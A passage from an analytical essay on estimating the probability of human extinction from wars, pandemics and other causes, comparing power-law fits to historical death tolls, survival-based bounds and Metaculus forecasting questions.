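In the comments, Ryan Greenblatt disputed Grilo's use of the median. He argued that someone who can't tell which curve is right should average the curves' probabilities, even if one high number then dominates. Grilo objected that averaging gives a single extreme curve too much influence. In his first study, the 33 best-fitting curves gave an average probability of about 10⁻¹³ a year. Adding the next curve, which gave 0.0219%, raised the average to 6 × 10⁻⁶.

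Greenblatt has the better of this argument. The identity behind indicator questions applies here too, with each curve in place of an answer to the indicator:

P(extinction) = sum of P(curve is right) × P(extinction, given that curve).

If someone gives the power law a 1% chance of being right, it adds 0.00012% a year to their estimate of extinction risk, which is about 20 million times Grilo's estimate. To reach an estimate as low as his, they would have to give the power law a chance of less than one in two billion.

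Grilo is right, though, that the curves shouldn't count equally. The selection of curves in a software library is arbitrary, and some of them are absurd. If the true annual risk were 15.7%, humanity would have had almost no chance of surviving from 1816 to 2014. But our survival doesn't help us choose between Clare's and Grilo's estimates, because the chance of surviving those 199 years would have been 98% at Clare's 0.0124% a year and practically 100% at Grilo's figure.

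Clare conceded in the comments on *Can a war cause human extinction?* that his estimate was probably too high and that he should have allowed for other curves. He thought Grilo's estimate was too low, because such a tiny starting probability would take an enormous amount of evidence to overcome. Grilo answered that he meant the number only as a summary of the evidence from past wars, not as his final view.

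### Would a war kill the last survivors?

A war needs armies, and armies need food, fuel and people to give orders. Long before everyone was dead, nobody would be left to organise the fighting. For humans to go extinct, the survivors would have to die from something else, such as hunger, radiation or disease, and the pattern in battle deaths has no obvious connection with any of these.

The objection is weaker for the lower rungs. It is quite possible that a power law describes wars up to a billion deaths but not the steps beyond, just as Richardson's pattern does not hold for wars with fewer than about 7,000 deaths. Forecasters would then have to estimate the probability of the step to extinction separately.

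In Grilo's curves, an annual extinction risk like Clare's implies at least a 14.8% chance that a war which kills 10% of humanity in a year also kills everyone. Grilo thought this far too high. Clare called it high but perhaps not ludicrous, and said his own estimate of the annual risk might be about ten times too large. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median forecasts for nuclear catastrophe and extinction implied that a catastrophe would become an extinction with a chance of 1.9% for superforecasters and 6.9% for nuclear experts. The Grilo curve that puts this chance at 1.44% gives an annual extinction risk of 3.4 × 10⁻⁷, which is about 360 times lower than Clare's estimate but more than five million times higher than Grilo's.

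Research on how wars grow gives some idea of where the power law might stop. In *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025) divided each year's battle deaths by the previous year's to get an escalation factor, using data from 1946 to 2008. In a typical year of war, deaths have a 10% chance of at least roughly doubling in the next year and a 1% chance of rising tenfold or more. Decreases of the same size are about equally likely.

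The exception is civil wars with more than about 500 deaths a year, which tend to de-escalate. Clauset and colleagues found no such tendency in wars between states. To test whether this could explain why interstate wars sometimes become enormous, they simulated wars by drawing a length, a first-year death toll and a series of escalation factors from the historical data. The model closely matched the interstate wars since 1823, including the largest, but produced too few large wars when escalation was left out.

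This supports the idea that a war between states can keep growing however large it already is. But the interstate evidence comes from only 18 wars, so Clauset and colleagues had to borrow the escalation factors from civil wars. To match the record, they also started interstate wars at 20 times the size of civil wars and let them escalate twice a year. Given these adjustments, the model shows only that escalation could explain the pattern.

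Extinction is also far outside the range of these data. In the worst year in the Correlates of War data, about 3.5 million combatants died, so a war would have to be about a thousand times as intense to kill 3.5 billion people in a year. On the escalation curve, a thousandfold increase in a single year has a chance of roughly one in 10,000. But a conflict that grows from 25 deaths to 25,000 is a skirmish turning into a war, which is little evidence of how much a war could escalate when it is already using most of the major powers' resources.

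Clauset and colleagues suggest that large civil wars calm down because a single country has only so many people to fight and rebels run out of resources, whereas wars between states can spread through alliances. A war that had already drawn in every major power would resemble a large civil war, with no new countries left to join. That is a reason to expect the curve to bend somewhere above the death toll of the Second World War, although nobody knows where.

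### Nuclear weapons

Another objection is that the next world war would not resemble the wars in the data. Clare argues that new weapons and a more connected world, not just bad luck, made the Second World War so large, and that the possible size of wars has grown again since. About a third of the Correlates of War data predates 1900. Cirillo and Taleb similarly point out that a war in ancient Italy could not have harmed anyone in Australia.

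Grilo replies that weapons also improved between 1400 and 2000, without a clear rise in the share of humanity killed in conflicts. He adds that the area that a nuclear first strike could destroy has shrunk by 89% since its peak in 1962. He estimates the annual probability of extinction from nuclear war at 5.53 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is nearly 9,000 times his figure based on past wars but still tiny.

The long record is reasonable evidence that better weapons don't always make wars deadlier, but it is poor evidence about nuclear war because no war in the data included a nuclear exchange. Measuring the area destroyed by explosions also leaves out nuclear winter, the main way such a war might kill people in countries that took no part.

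Greenblatt proposed testing Grilo's method on deaths from asteroids over the last 200 years. Almost nobody has died this way, so the method would imply that an impact that kills a billion people is practically impossible, but astronomers know from their counts of asteroids that it isn't. Grilo agreed that his method suits wars better than asteroids, since past wars have killed millions. But nuclear war may be more like an asteroid impact than like the wars of the nineteenth century. ÓhÉigeartaigh, in *Extinction of the human species*, says extinction would take events that have either been very improbable historically or never happened at all, and a curve fitted to past deaths can help only with the improbable ones.

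Nuclear weapons could also make wars both rarer and more dangerous. Suppose fear of them halves the chance of a world war, but the chance that such a war would kill everyone rises from 0.1% to 1%. The risk of extinction from a world war would then be five times as high, even though the historical record would show only a long peace.

Even a war that left many survivors could lead to extinction indirectly. One reader of *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated* argues that most of the existential risk from nuclear weapons is indirect. A nuclear war might end international cooperation, for example, or lead to the release of biological weapons while weakening the defences against them. Counts of battle deaths would not include these effects. To account for them, a forecaster would need to know how deadly a pandemic could become.

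## Extrapolating from the death tolls of pandemics

Pandemics have killed larger shares of humanity than any war on record. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) collects estimates that the Plague of Justinian killed 62.5 million people in 541 and 542, or 29% of everyone alive, and that the Black Death killed 137.5 million, or 35%, between 1331 and 1353. The Plague of Justinian would count as a global catastrophe even on the lowest estimate of 25 million deaths. So if these figures are roughly right, at least one disease has reached the 10% rung of the severity ladder.

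### Deaths per outbreak

Cirillo and Taleb listed 72 epidemics since 429 BC, each with more than 1,000 deaths. The median toll was 76,000 and the average 4.9 million. They used the same method as in their study of war, now with a ceiling of 7.7 billion people, and fitted a generalised Pareto curve to the 25 epidemics with at least 200,000 deaths. Its shape parameter, ξ, came to 1.62, with a standard error of 0.52. The tail exponent is

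α = 1 + 1/ξ,

which happens to be 1.62 as well, almost the same as the 1.63 from their war data. For epidemics above the threshold, the average implied by the curve is 20.1 million deaths, compared with 13.9 million for those on record.

The curve implies that a pandemic that kills 10% of humanity has a 4.8% chance of leaving fewer than 5,000 survivors. That chance is about 1% if ξ is one standard error lower and about 10% if it is one standard error higher.

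Cirillo and Taleb tested whether bad data could explain the heavy tail. They changed every death toll at random by up to 20%, and separately removed up to seven epidemics, repeating each test 10,000 times. The tail stayed heavy in both tests. However, 20% is a small error for such old events, since estimates for the Black Death run from 75 to 200 million deaths. They report that their conclusions also hold if they use all the lowest or all the highest estimates.

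As with wars, the choice of curve is a bigger problem. In *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, Corral (2020) fitted the same 72 epidemics with a log-normal curve, in which the logarithms of the death tolls follow a bell curve. It fitted well (p = 0.95, where a low value would be a reason to reject it). A power law for epidemics above 33,000 deaths also passed (p = 0.21). The two curves lie close together over the recorded epidemics, but if we extend both to today's population without a ceiling, the chance that a pandemic which kills 10% of humanity goes on to kill everyone is 11% on the log-normal and 45% on the power law.

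### Deaths per head per year

Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, measured the intensity of epidemics as deaths divided by world population and by the epidemic's duration in years. This measure changes the ranking of epidemics considerably. The intensities below use Cirillo and Taleb's death tolls, populations and dates, and count the first and last years in full.

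| Epidemic | Deaths | Duration | Deaths per 1,000 people per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plague of Justinian | 62.5 million | 2 years | 147 |
| Black Death | 137.5 million | 23 years | 15 |
| Third plague pandemic (1855–1960) | 18.5 million | 106 years | 0.14 |
| Spanish flu (1918–1920) | 58.5 million | 3 years | 8.5 |

The Spanish flu killed about three times as many people as the third plague pandemic, but its intensity was about 60 times as high. Marani and colleagues use a lower death toll for the Spanish flu, 32 million, and get an intensity of 5.7.

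"Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics" covers 395 epidemics between 1600 and 1945, of which 182 had known durations and death tolls. It leaves out later epidemics, and any ended by vaccines or effective treatments, to focus on diseases that had run their course. A generalised Pareto curve fitted the intensities over almost four orders of magnitude, with a ξ of 1.40, which gives the tail of the probability density an exponent of 1.71.

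That exponent implies a slightly thinner tail than the 1.62 for deaths per outbreak. The two measures can have different exponents because epidemics vary in length and in the size of the population they strike. A long epidemic, for example, can have a huge death toll but a low intensity. Without that variation, intensity would be the death toll multiplied by a constant, which would not change the exponent. The two studies also cover different periods, and the one that starts in 1600 excludes the Black Death and the Plague of Justinian. The difference may also be sampling error, because one standard error either side of Cirillo and Taleb's ξ gives exponents from 1.47 to 1.91.

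Marani and colleagues assumed that the curve for intensity has stayed the same since 1600 while the number of epidemics has changed. If P(i) is the chance that an epidemic stays below intensity i, and n epidemics occur in a year, the chance that all of them stay below it is P(i)ⁿ. Averaging over the years in a 20-year period gives

chance of an epidemic of intensity i or more in a year = 1 − average of P(i)ⁿ.

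Around 1918, an epidemic at least as intense as the Spanish flu could be expected every 91 years. Based on the number of epidemics from 2000 to 2019, the expected interval is 400 years. If environmental change tripled the rate at which new diseases emerge, it would fall to 127 years. The journal's *Correction for Marani et al., Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2023) is worth checking before reusing these figures.

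Intensity has no upper limit, since a disease that killed everyone in six months would have an intensity of 2,000 deaths per 1,000 people per year. Marani and colleagues prefer it partly because, without a limit, they don't need to decide how the curve behaves as deaths approach the world population. But a severity ladder is based on total deaths, so anyone using intensity to build one has to assume how long the pandemic lasts. A pandemic could kill 10% of humanity at an intensity of 100 for one year or 20 for five years. On their curve, intensities at least that high would occur about every 3,100 and 1,000 years, respectively, if epidemics stayed as frequent as they have been recently.

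In a conference abstract with the same title, Marani and colleagues assumed that people would need one year to develop a vaccine or treatment and begin distributing it. On that assumption, they estimated that a pandemic that kills most of humanity would occur at least once every 12,000 years on average. The estimate doesn't cover how likely such a pandemic would be to kill everyone.

### Simulated epidemics

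Researchers can also fill in the upper part of the curve by simulating epidemics, much as insurers simulate storms. Ginkgo Biosecurity's *How big is the risk of epidemics really* describes estimates of this kind, which the company published in a working paper with the Center for Global Development, a think tank. Its modellers used historical data for frequent epidemics and simulations for the rare, very deadly ones. The simulations suggest that an event with the death toll of COVID-19 has a 2% to 3% chance each year, or about once in 33 to 50 years. Marani and colleagues' estimate is fairly close, with an epidemic as intense as COVID-19 occurring every 59 years.

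Cirillo and Taleb oppose using epidemiological models to manage extreme risks, because small errors in assumptions about how a disease spreads can compound into enormous errors in the number of deaths. They think planners should look at historical extremes instead of a model's average outcome. REPPARE's *When models and reality clash* (2024), a review from a University of Leeds project, calls the Ginkgo model's probabilities for the deadliest events historically unrealistic and argues that the model probably overestimates average yearly deaths by a wide margin. Better detection may make outbreaks seem more common when their real frequency is stable or falling.

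Simulations of this kind can be useful even if they don't estimate the probability of extinction. In *Investing in Pandemic Prevention, Preparedness, and Response*, Sharma and colleagues recommend using their estimates for decisions about financing and preparedness, despite substantial uncertainty about the tail. But when Marani and colleagues wrote, COVID-19 had officially killed about 3.5 million people, or roughly 0.05% of humanity. A global catastrophe would have to kill more than 200 times as many, and even a correct estimate of its probability would not tell us the probability of extinction.

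### The step to extinction

In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017), Millett and Snyder-Beattie tried to estimate the whole risk from biological weapons and accidents, including that step. They used three models and described the results as first guesses.

The numbers for one model come from an informal survey at a 2008 conference in Oxford on global catastrophic risks. The median participant gave a 2% chance that an engineered pandemic would cause human extinction by 2100, and a 0.05% chance that a natural one would. The survey asked directly about extinction, but the answers are pure judgement, and nobody had checked how accurate the participants were on other questions.

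Another model starts with research on pathogens that could cause pandemics. An earlier risk assessment had put the annual chance of a pandemic from an accident in an American laboratory at 0.002% to 0.1%. Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled this to include deliberate misuse and multiplied it by four to include other countries, which gives 0.016% to 0.8%. They then assumed that one in 10,000 such pandemics would lead to extinction or the permanent collapse of civilisation, a figure they call somewhat arbitrary. The resulting annual probability of such an outcome is between 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ and 8 × 10⁻⁷.

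The last model extends power laws, but they come from terrorism and war, not from epidemics. For attacks with chemical or biological weapons, the chance of at least x deaths is roughly x^(−0.5), so the chance that an attack kills more than five billion people is

(5 billion)^(−0.5) = 0.000014.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed one attack a year and a 10% chance that an attack killing more than five billion people would lead to extinction, for instance because society broke down. This gives an extinction risk of 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ a year. For war, they used an exponent of 0.41 and assumed one new war every two years. They also assumed that biological weapons would be responsible for 10% of wars with more than five billion deaths, and that 10% of those would end in extinction. This gives a risk of 5 × 10⁻⁷ a year.

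| Model | Basis for the earlier steps | Assumed last step | Extinction risk per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | Judgement | None, as the survey asked about extinction | 0.05% to 2% |
| Laboratory research | A risk assessment | 1 in 10,000 pandemics | 0.00016% to 0.008% |
| Terrorism | Past attacks | 10% above five billion deaths | 0.014% |
| War | Past wars, and an assumed 10% share for biological weapons | 10% above five billion deaths | 0.005% |

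The highest figure is 12,500 times the lowest. There are no data for the last step in any row, and the answer changes in proportion to the value assumed for it.

The earlier steps are also weaker than they look. The formulas for terrorism and war start the power law at one death, which assumes that every event killed someone. But only one of the 42 bioterrorism incidents that the risk assessment lists for 1972 to 2014 killed anyone. Counting only deadly attacks would divide the terrorism estimate by about 40. For war, the error probably makes the estimate too low, because lists of wars usually include only those with at least 1,000 battle deaths. Starting the power law at 1,000 deaths would raise the war estimate 17-fold. The deadliest biological attack that Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite, by Japan in China, killed an estimated 30,000 people, so five billion deaths would be more than 150,000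 times as many.

"Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity" had little need for a precise probability of extinction, because it compares the cost of preventing extinction with that of preventing smaller attacks. It values the future lost through extinction at about 10¹⁶ years of life, so even its lowest estimate of the probability makes preventing extinction at least 100 times as cost-effective. That margin doesn't help someone who wants to know the probability itself.

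### Whether past epidemics are a guide

Manheim (2018), in *Questioning Estimates of Natural Pandemic Risk*, argues that the risk of very large natural pandemics is more uncertain than the historical record or earlier analyses suggest. Those analyses reasoned that such pandemics must be rare because history contains almost none, but Manheim replies that historical data suffer from selection bias and that the risk changes over time. For example, a disease that destroyed an isolated people with no written records might not appear in any list of epidemics.

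Biology also gives reasons to expect the curve to bend downwards at the highest death tolls. Millett and Snyder-Beattie note that lethality often comes at the expense of transmission, so a disease that is extreme in both may be less likely to evolve. Rabies kills almost everyone who goes untreated, and the 1918 flu reached almost every community in the world, but no known disease does both. A curve fitted mostly to smaller epidemics could easily fail to reflect such a limit.

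Disease can kill a far larger share of a population than the third of humanity that the Black Death killed. When Europeans brought several new diseases to North America at once, the Massachusett lost 86% of their population, the Quiripi-Unquachog 95% and the Western Abenaki 98%. These are among the most extreme cases known, and they occurred in peoples without immunity. But even a 98% loss worldwide would leave about 160 million people. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that an extinction-level catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone in every environment humans inhabit, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or have children. Disease has driven other species to extinction, mostly amphibians, but the only mammal Millett and Snyder-Beattie mention is a rat that lived on a single island.

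Since the Black Death, advances in medicine have tended to reduce deaths from pandemics, while faster travel has tended to increase them. Marani and colleagues cite modelling suggesting that COVID-19 would have killed up to eight times as many people in some countries without measures such as quarantine. On their curve, an epidemic as intense as COVID-19 occurs every 59 years on average, and one eight times as intense occurs every 209 years. The response may therefore have prevented a much rarer kind of disaster. But aircraft can carry a disease around the world before anyone has identified it. A curve fitted to epidemics before 1945 reflects neither modern vaccines nor modern air travel, so it can't show which matters more for the deadliest diseases.

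### Humanity's survival so far

There is one check that doesn't depend on death tolls. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, start from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the annual risk of extinction from all natural causes is a constant μ, the chance of surviving t years is

e^(−μt).

If the extinction risk were one in 87,000 a year, humanity would have had only a 10% chance of surviving 200,000 years, so the true risk is probably lower. At one in 14,000 a year, the chance would have been about one in a million, which almost rules out any higher risk. Over the two million years since the genus *Homo* appeared, the annual risk that gives a 10% chance of survival is one in 870,000, although several species within the genus died out during that time.

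One objection is that only survivors can do this calculation, so they would find a long record of survival even if the risk had been high. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled this by assuming that a species must develop science before it can examine its past. If the risk were high, few species would survive long enough to develop science, and most of those would have done so unusually quickly, so their records would be short. In the simplest version of the model, the correction changes the bounds by less than a factor of two. The correction is large only if science could hardly have developed much sooner than it did, which they consider implausible.

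The bound is low enough to test some of the estimates above. The conference survey's 0.05% for a natural pandemic by 2100 is about one in 180,000 a year, which is below the bound based on our species but above the one based on the genus. Cirillo and Taleb's curve implies that one in 1,600 epidemics with at least 200,000 deaths would leave fewer than 5,000 survivors. Their list has 12 such epidemics since 1800, so the annual risk would be about one in 29,000. If early humans had faced the same risk, they would have had a 0.1% chance of surviving for 200,000 years.

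That is evidence against extending the curve so far, but only if the risk has stayed constant or fallen, which is the bound's main assumption. Early humans lived in small, scattered groups, and a disease that killed one group might never have reached the next. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues concede that modern travel could spread a disease that would once have stayed local. They suggest asking how much modern conditions would need to have raised the risk. Someone who puts the risk from natural disease at one in 1,000 a year must believe they have made it at least 14 times as high as the most cautious bound allows, or 870 times as high as the strictest one allows.

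Engineered pathogens are outside the bound altogether, because nobody faced them for almost all of those 200,000 years.

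## Metaculus's Ragnarök series

Engineered pathogens and advanced AI have no history of death tolls to fit a curve to, so every step of a severity ladder for them has to depend on judgement. Metaculus has collected such judgements since October 2018 in its Ragnarök series, named after the doom of the gods in Norse myth. Tamay Besiroglu, who later co-founded the research organisation Epoch AI, wrote the original questions, and hundreds of volunteers have answered them.

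### The questions and their deadlines

For the lowest rung, Tamay (2018) asked in *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%* whether there will be a global catastrophe from any cause, meaning a loss of at least 10% of the population within five years. A falling birth rate alone could not cause one, because even if nobody had another child, ordinary deaths would shrink the population by only about 4% in five years.

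Further questions are about whether such a catastrophe, if it occurs, will be due to nuclear war, biotechnology, AI, climate change or geoengineering, or nanotechnology. Natural pandemics and "other risks" were added later. Each cause then has its own question about near-extinction, meaning the loss of at least 95% of the population within 25 years. The AI version is in Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019).

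| Question | Opened | Closes | Scheduled resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the population fall by 10%? | 11 October 2018 | 1 January 2100 | 2 January 2100 |
| If so, will AI be the cause? | 13 October 2018 | 1 January 2100 | 31 January 2100 |
| After a nuclear catastrophe, will it fall by 95%? | 22 November 2018 | 31 December 2099 | 31 May 2101 |
| After an AI catastrophe, will it fall by 95%? | 13 January 2019 | 31 December 2099 | 15 June 2101 |
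| After a catastrophe from "other risks", will it fall by 95%? | 29 December 2021 | 31 December 2099 | 31 December 2124 |

Even the lowest rung stays open until 2100 unless the catastrophe happens first. The dates for the higher rung are also a little too early, because a catastrophe that begins in 2095 could take until 2120 to kill 95% of humanity. Of the near-extinction questions in the table, only the one on "other risks" leaves time for that.

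Suppose a nuclear war in 2045 kills 15% of humanity. The lowest rung would resolve yes, and so would the question about nuclear war as the cause. The nuclear near-extinction question might stay open until 2070, in case famine or disease killed most of the survivors. Without an AI catastrophe, the forecasts on the AI near-extinction question could never be checked.

### Multiplying the answers

To get an overall probability of near-extinction, multiply the three answers for each cause and add up the results:

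P(near-extinction) = sum over causes of P(catastrophe) × P(this cause, given a catastrophe) × P(near-extinction, given a catastrophe from this cause).

Tamay's *A Global Catastrophe This Century* uses this formula to convert an 18% chance of catastrophe into a 3.67% chance of near-extinction, with AI accounting for 70% of the latter. Adding the causes together double-counts futures in which more than one of them brings near-extinction. This makes little difference, since treating the causes as independent lowers the total only to 3.64%.

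Tamay used the "Metaculus prediction", which gives more weight to people with good records on resolved questions. It also moves the forecast further towards 0% or 100% when many of these people agree, an adjustment known as extremising. Visitors to the site usually see a different figure, the community prediction, which is a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts.

The next table shows the Metaculus predictions for September 2023 from *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* (2021), a post that Tamay has updated twice. The last column is the second figure divided by the first.

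| Cause | Catastrophe by 2100 | Near-extinction by 2100 | Step probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 6.16% | 3.39% | 55% |
| Nuclear war | 2.86% | 0.06% | 2% |
| Engineered pathogens | 1.52% | 0.07% | 5% |
| Other risks | 1.52% | 0.13% | 9% |
| Natural pandemics | 0.62% | – | – |
| Nanotechnology | 0.02% | 0.01% | too small to tell |
| Climate change or geoengineering | 0.00% | 0.00% | – |
| Sum | 12.70% | 3.66% | |

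On these figures, AI is about twice as likely as nuclear war to cause a catastrophe, but more than 50 times as likely to cause near-extinction. Forecasters may think that an AI system able to kill a tenth of humanity could kill nearly everyone. Superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament also thought an AI catastrophe was far more likely than a nuclear one to end in extinction.

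Earlier versions of the table show which part of the severity ladder changed. Tamay's first version of *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* survives as an audio recording.

| | 2021 | June 2022 | September 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 3.99% | 3.06% | 6.16% |
| Step to near-extinction | 47% | 51% | 55% |
| Nuclear catastrophe | 4.18% | 1.87% | 2.86% |
| Step to near-extinction | 7% | 3% | 2% |
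| Engineered pathogen catastrophe | 4.18% | 2.21% | 1.52% |
| Step to near-extinction | 4% | 3% | 5% |

Between June 2022 and September 2023, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released, the probability Metaculus forecasters gave to near-extinction from AI more than doubled. Almost all of the rise came from a higher probability of an AI catastrophe, while the probability that such a catastrophe would lead to near-extinction hardly changed.

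The post's table is a better source to quote than the text around it, which still uses figures from June 2022. The text gives a 17% chance of catastrophe and a 1.9% chance of near-extinction, supposedly on the assumption that the causes are independent. On that assumption, the 2023 table gives 12.16% and 3.65%. In the June 2022 table, the near-extinction column added up to 1.87%. Each catastrophe figure in that table is a whole-number percentage of 17% (the 3.06% for AI is 18% of it), so 17% was apparently the forecast for the lowest rung itself and wasn't calculated by assuming independence. Someone who repeated the 1.9% in 2024 would have reported about half the near-extinction risk that the forecasts implied.

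### The community's numbers since 2023

The community prediction for a global catastrophe was 24% in May 2021 and 30% in October 2024. By August 2025 it had reached 35%, with 398 forecasters, and the middle half of their forecasts ranged from 10% to 60%. In October 2025 it was 33%, with 413 forecasters.

The AI near-extinction question has been far less stable. In October 2024, Tamay's question had a median of 68% from 226 forecasters. After only four more forecasters joined, Metaculus listed it at 57%. It fell to 22% by August 2025, and the latest figure, from 309 forecasters, is 30%.

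Four newcomers could hardly have moved an ordinary median by 11 points, so some of the earlier forecasters probably changed their answers too. A median also moves easily when forecasters fall into two camps, because it then lies in the gap between them, where there are few forecasts. The 2025 forecasters may have known something that the 2024 forecasters did not, but the data contain no evidence of this, and we can't learn which group was right unless an AI catastrophe happens.

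A swing of this size matters because the answer is multiplied by the other forecasts to get the final estimate. In October 2024, the community gave AI a 37% chance of being the cause of a catastrophe, if one occurred. Multiplying 30% by 37% and 68% gives a 7.5% chance of near-extinction from AI. The later figures of 33%, 25% and 30% give 2.5%. The estimate fell by two thirds even though the forecast for a catastrophe rose slightly, from 30% to 33%.

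The full calculation below uses recent community figures, with 33% for the lowest rung. The figures were recorded on somewhat different dates, and the 27% for engineered pathogens is older than most of the others.

| Cause | Share of catastrophes | Near-extinction, given a catastrophe from this cause | Near-extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 25% | 30% | 2.5% |
| Other risks | 20.6% | 23.9% | 1.6% |
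| Engineered pathogens | 27% | 7% | 0.6% |
| Nuclear war | 26% | 5% | 0.4% |
| Nanotechnology | 2% | 49% | 0.3% |
| Climate change or geoengineering | 10% | 1% | 0.03% |
| Natural pandemics | 9% | 1% | 0.03% |
| Sum | 120% | | 5.5% |

According to Metaculus, the AI share comes from 468 people, but other entries come from far fewer. Only 33 people had answered Tamay's question on whether "other risks" would be the cause, and 34 had answered the question on what would follow. Their estimates for these unnamed risks make up almost a third of the total. Metaculus added the near-extinction question for natural pandemics only in April 2024, and its 1% comes from 18 forecasters.

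### Cause shares that do not add up to 100%

The shares in the table add up to 120%, and an earlier set of community figures added up to 132%. The totals can exceed 100% because the questions do not seem to be limited to the first disaster. As a reader of Tamay's post pointed out, there could be a nuclear catastrophe in 2030 and an engineered pandemic in 2060. The shares then add up to the average number of causes in futures with at least one catastrophe. If the seven causes were independent and together gave a 33% chance of at least one catastrophe, the sum would be about 117%, so the community's 120% is quite reasonable. Even 132% could be right if one catastrophe makes others more likely, or if a disaster such as a nuclear war started by an AI system counts under two headings.

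A sum below 100% is much harder to defend. "Other risks" covers whatever the remaining questions leave out, so every catastrophe must have at least one of the seven causes. But the shares behind the June 2022 table add up to only 57%, which, taken literally, would leave more than two in five catastrophes without a cause.

Extremising is a likely cause. Suppose seven causes are equally likely and everyone gives each of them 14%. Because forecasters agree on every question, the platform might lower each answer to 8%, which would reduce the total from about 100% to 56%. The adjustment can improve forecasts of separate yes-or-no events, but applying it to a list of alternatives one question at a time makes all their probabilities too low.

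The same adjustment causes a larger error on a ladder, because the errors in each answer multiply. If the true answers for AI are 35%, 25% and 30%, the chance of near-extinction is 2.6%. If extremising turns them into 25%, 15% and 20%, it falls to 0.75%. So part of the difference between the low risks in Tamay's tables and the crowd's may come from the formula that combines the answers of people with good records, rather than from those people being less worried.

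Leaving out the adjustment does not fully solve the problem, since worried people tend to give high answers to all three questions. Suppose one person answers 60%, 60% and 80%, and another answers 10% to all three. Multiplying each person's answers gives estimates of near-extinction from AI of 28.8% and 0.1%, which average about 14%. Averaging the answers to each question first and then multiplying gives 5.5%. The two methods can disagree even when every forecaster is consistent, although experiments have shown that individual forecasters often are not.

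### Near-extinction and extinction

A year before the series began, a Metaculus user posted a simpler question, *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (jzima, 2017). It had about 1,800 forecasters in October 2025, far more than any question in the series, and the community prediction was 1%. That is about the same as the superforecasters' 1% in the tournament, but the community's 33% for a global catastrophe is nearly four times the superforecasters' 9%. Metaculus forecasters as a group seem to think a catastrophe is more likely than the superforecasters do, but less likely to lead to extinction if it happens.

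Dickens (2025), in *Is It So Much to Ask for a Nice Reliable Aggregated X-Risk Forecast?*, cites the two sets of forecasts as an apparent contradiction. The extinction question was then at 0.3%, but he calculated from the series that the chance of the population falling by more than 95% was 12.16% using the community's figures, or 3.66% using Metaculus' own. The 12.16% may be a mistake, because the September 2023 table gives exactly that chance for a catastrophe, which requires a loss of only 10%, if the causes are independent.

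One reader defended Metaculus with a shorter calculation. A 35% chance of a global catastrophe and a 10% chance that it becomes a near-extinction give a 3.5% chance of near-extinction, and the extinction question had by then risen to 0.5%. These forecasts are consistent if one near-extinction in seven ends in extinction, which is a coherent view even if someone may find that fraction too low or too high.

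Another Metaculus question covers this missing step, the chance that extinction follows within 20 years if the population falls below 400 million (about 5% of today's) by 2100. The 44 people who had answered by October 2025 put it at 22%. Multiplying this by the 5.5% in the table above gives 1.2%, close to the 1% on the extinction question.

The agreement is partly luck. With the AI figures of October 2024, the same step would have put the risk of extinction from AI alone at about 1.7%. The deadlines also differ. A catastrophe in 2099 could lead to near-extinction in the 2120s, too late to count as extinction before 2100. And when Metaculus had 1,285 forecasters on the extinction question, the middle half of their answers ran from 0.1% to 8%, and a forecast near either end would not have matched.

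Two other comparisons are harder to explain. The user lbiii (2024) asked whether AI would push the human population below 5,000 by 2100, and the community gave it a 2% chance, twice its forecast for extinction from any cause. Both forecasts could be right, since the population could fall below 5,000 without reaching zero. If so, people would still be alive in 2100 in at least half of the futures where AI reduced the population that far. Few people who worry about AI describe a future with a small number of survivors. Rounding could account for some of the gap, since 1.5% and 1.4% would appear as 2% and 1%. The rest probably comes from different people answering the two questions.

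Metaculus has a second severity ladder for nuclear war, which starts from the number of detonations. In *If there's a nuclear conflict involving >1,000 detonations, will humanity be extinct*, 57 forecasters gave a 4% chance of extinction within 50 years. Forecasts on related questions were 57% for more than four billion deaths within ten years and 37% for a population below 400 million after 50 years. In the Ragnarök series, by contrast, 196 forecasters gave a nuclear catastrophe only a 5% chance of becoming a near-extinction.

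If 37% of wars with more than 1,000 detonations bring near-extinction, but only 5% of all nuclear catastrophes do, then at most about one nuclear catastrophe in seven can be a war of that size. The other six would have to kill hundreds of millions of people with fewer weapons, which could happen if smoke from a smaller war ruined harvests around the world. Probably few forecasters had worked this out, and the extra 25 years in which the population can fall explain only part of the difference between 37% and 5%. The step probability for nuclear war on Metaculus can therefore be low or high, depending on which question is used.

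### Why anyone would answer carefully

A commenter on Metaculus half-jokingly recommended giving extinction the lowest possible probability, since nobody will collect points if it happens. A reader of Tamay's post trusted these forecasts less as a result, because some forecasters might follow the advice. Another reader replied that the points are not worth lying for. He gave Metaculus a 6% chance of existing in 2100, the forecaster a 1% chance of being alive, and a 15% chance that she would still care about her score if both were true. That leaves about one chance in 10,000 that she would benefit from the trick, so even a slight wish to be accurate should outweigh it. He thought the temptation was real on questions with earlier deadlines. His reply defends forecasters' honesty, but if points in 2100 are worth nothing, they also give forecasters no reason to study a subject like nuclear winter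 before answering.

The forecasts then depend on who is interested enough to answer without a reward. Tamay suspects that people who worry about catastrophes are more likely to forecast them and to update their forecasts, which would bias the results upwards. These people also read one another's comments. Dickens quotes a forecaster who thinks one of his own comments arguably shifted the community's estimates by about 10%. A few hundred forecasts provide much less information than a few hundred independent opinions if many of the forecasters follow the same comment.

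Tamay admits there is little evidence that skill at forecasting the next few months or years carries over to decades, but he thinks combining the answers of hundreds of good forecasters is probably among the best cheap methods, and that the estimates should be taken "at least somewhat seriously". That seems fair for the lowest rung, where the estimate has stayed between 24% and 36% since 2021, but it is too generous for the AI step, where the estimate fell by two thirds in under a year.

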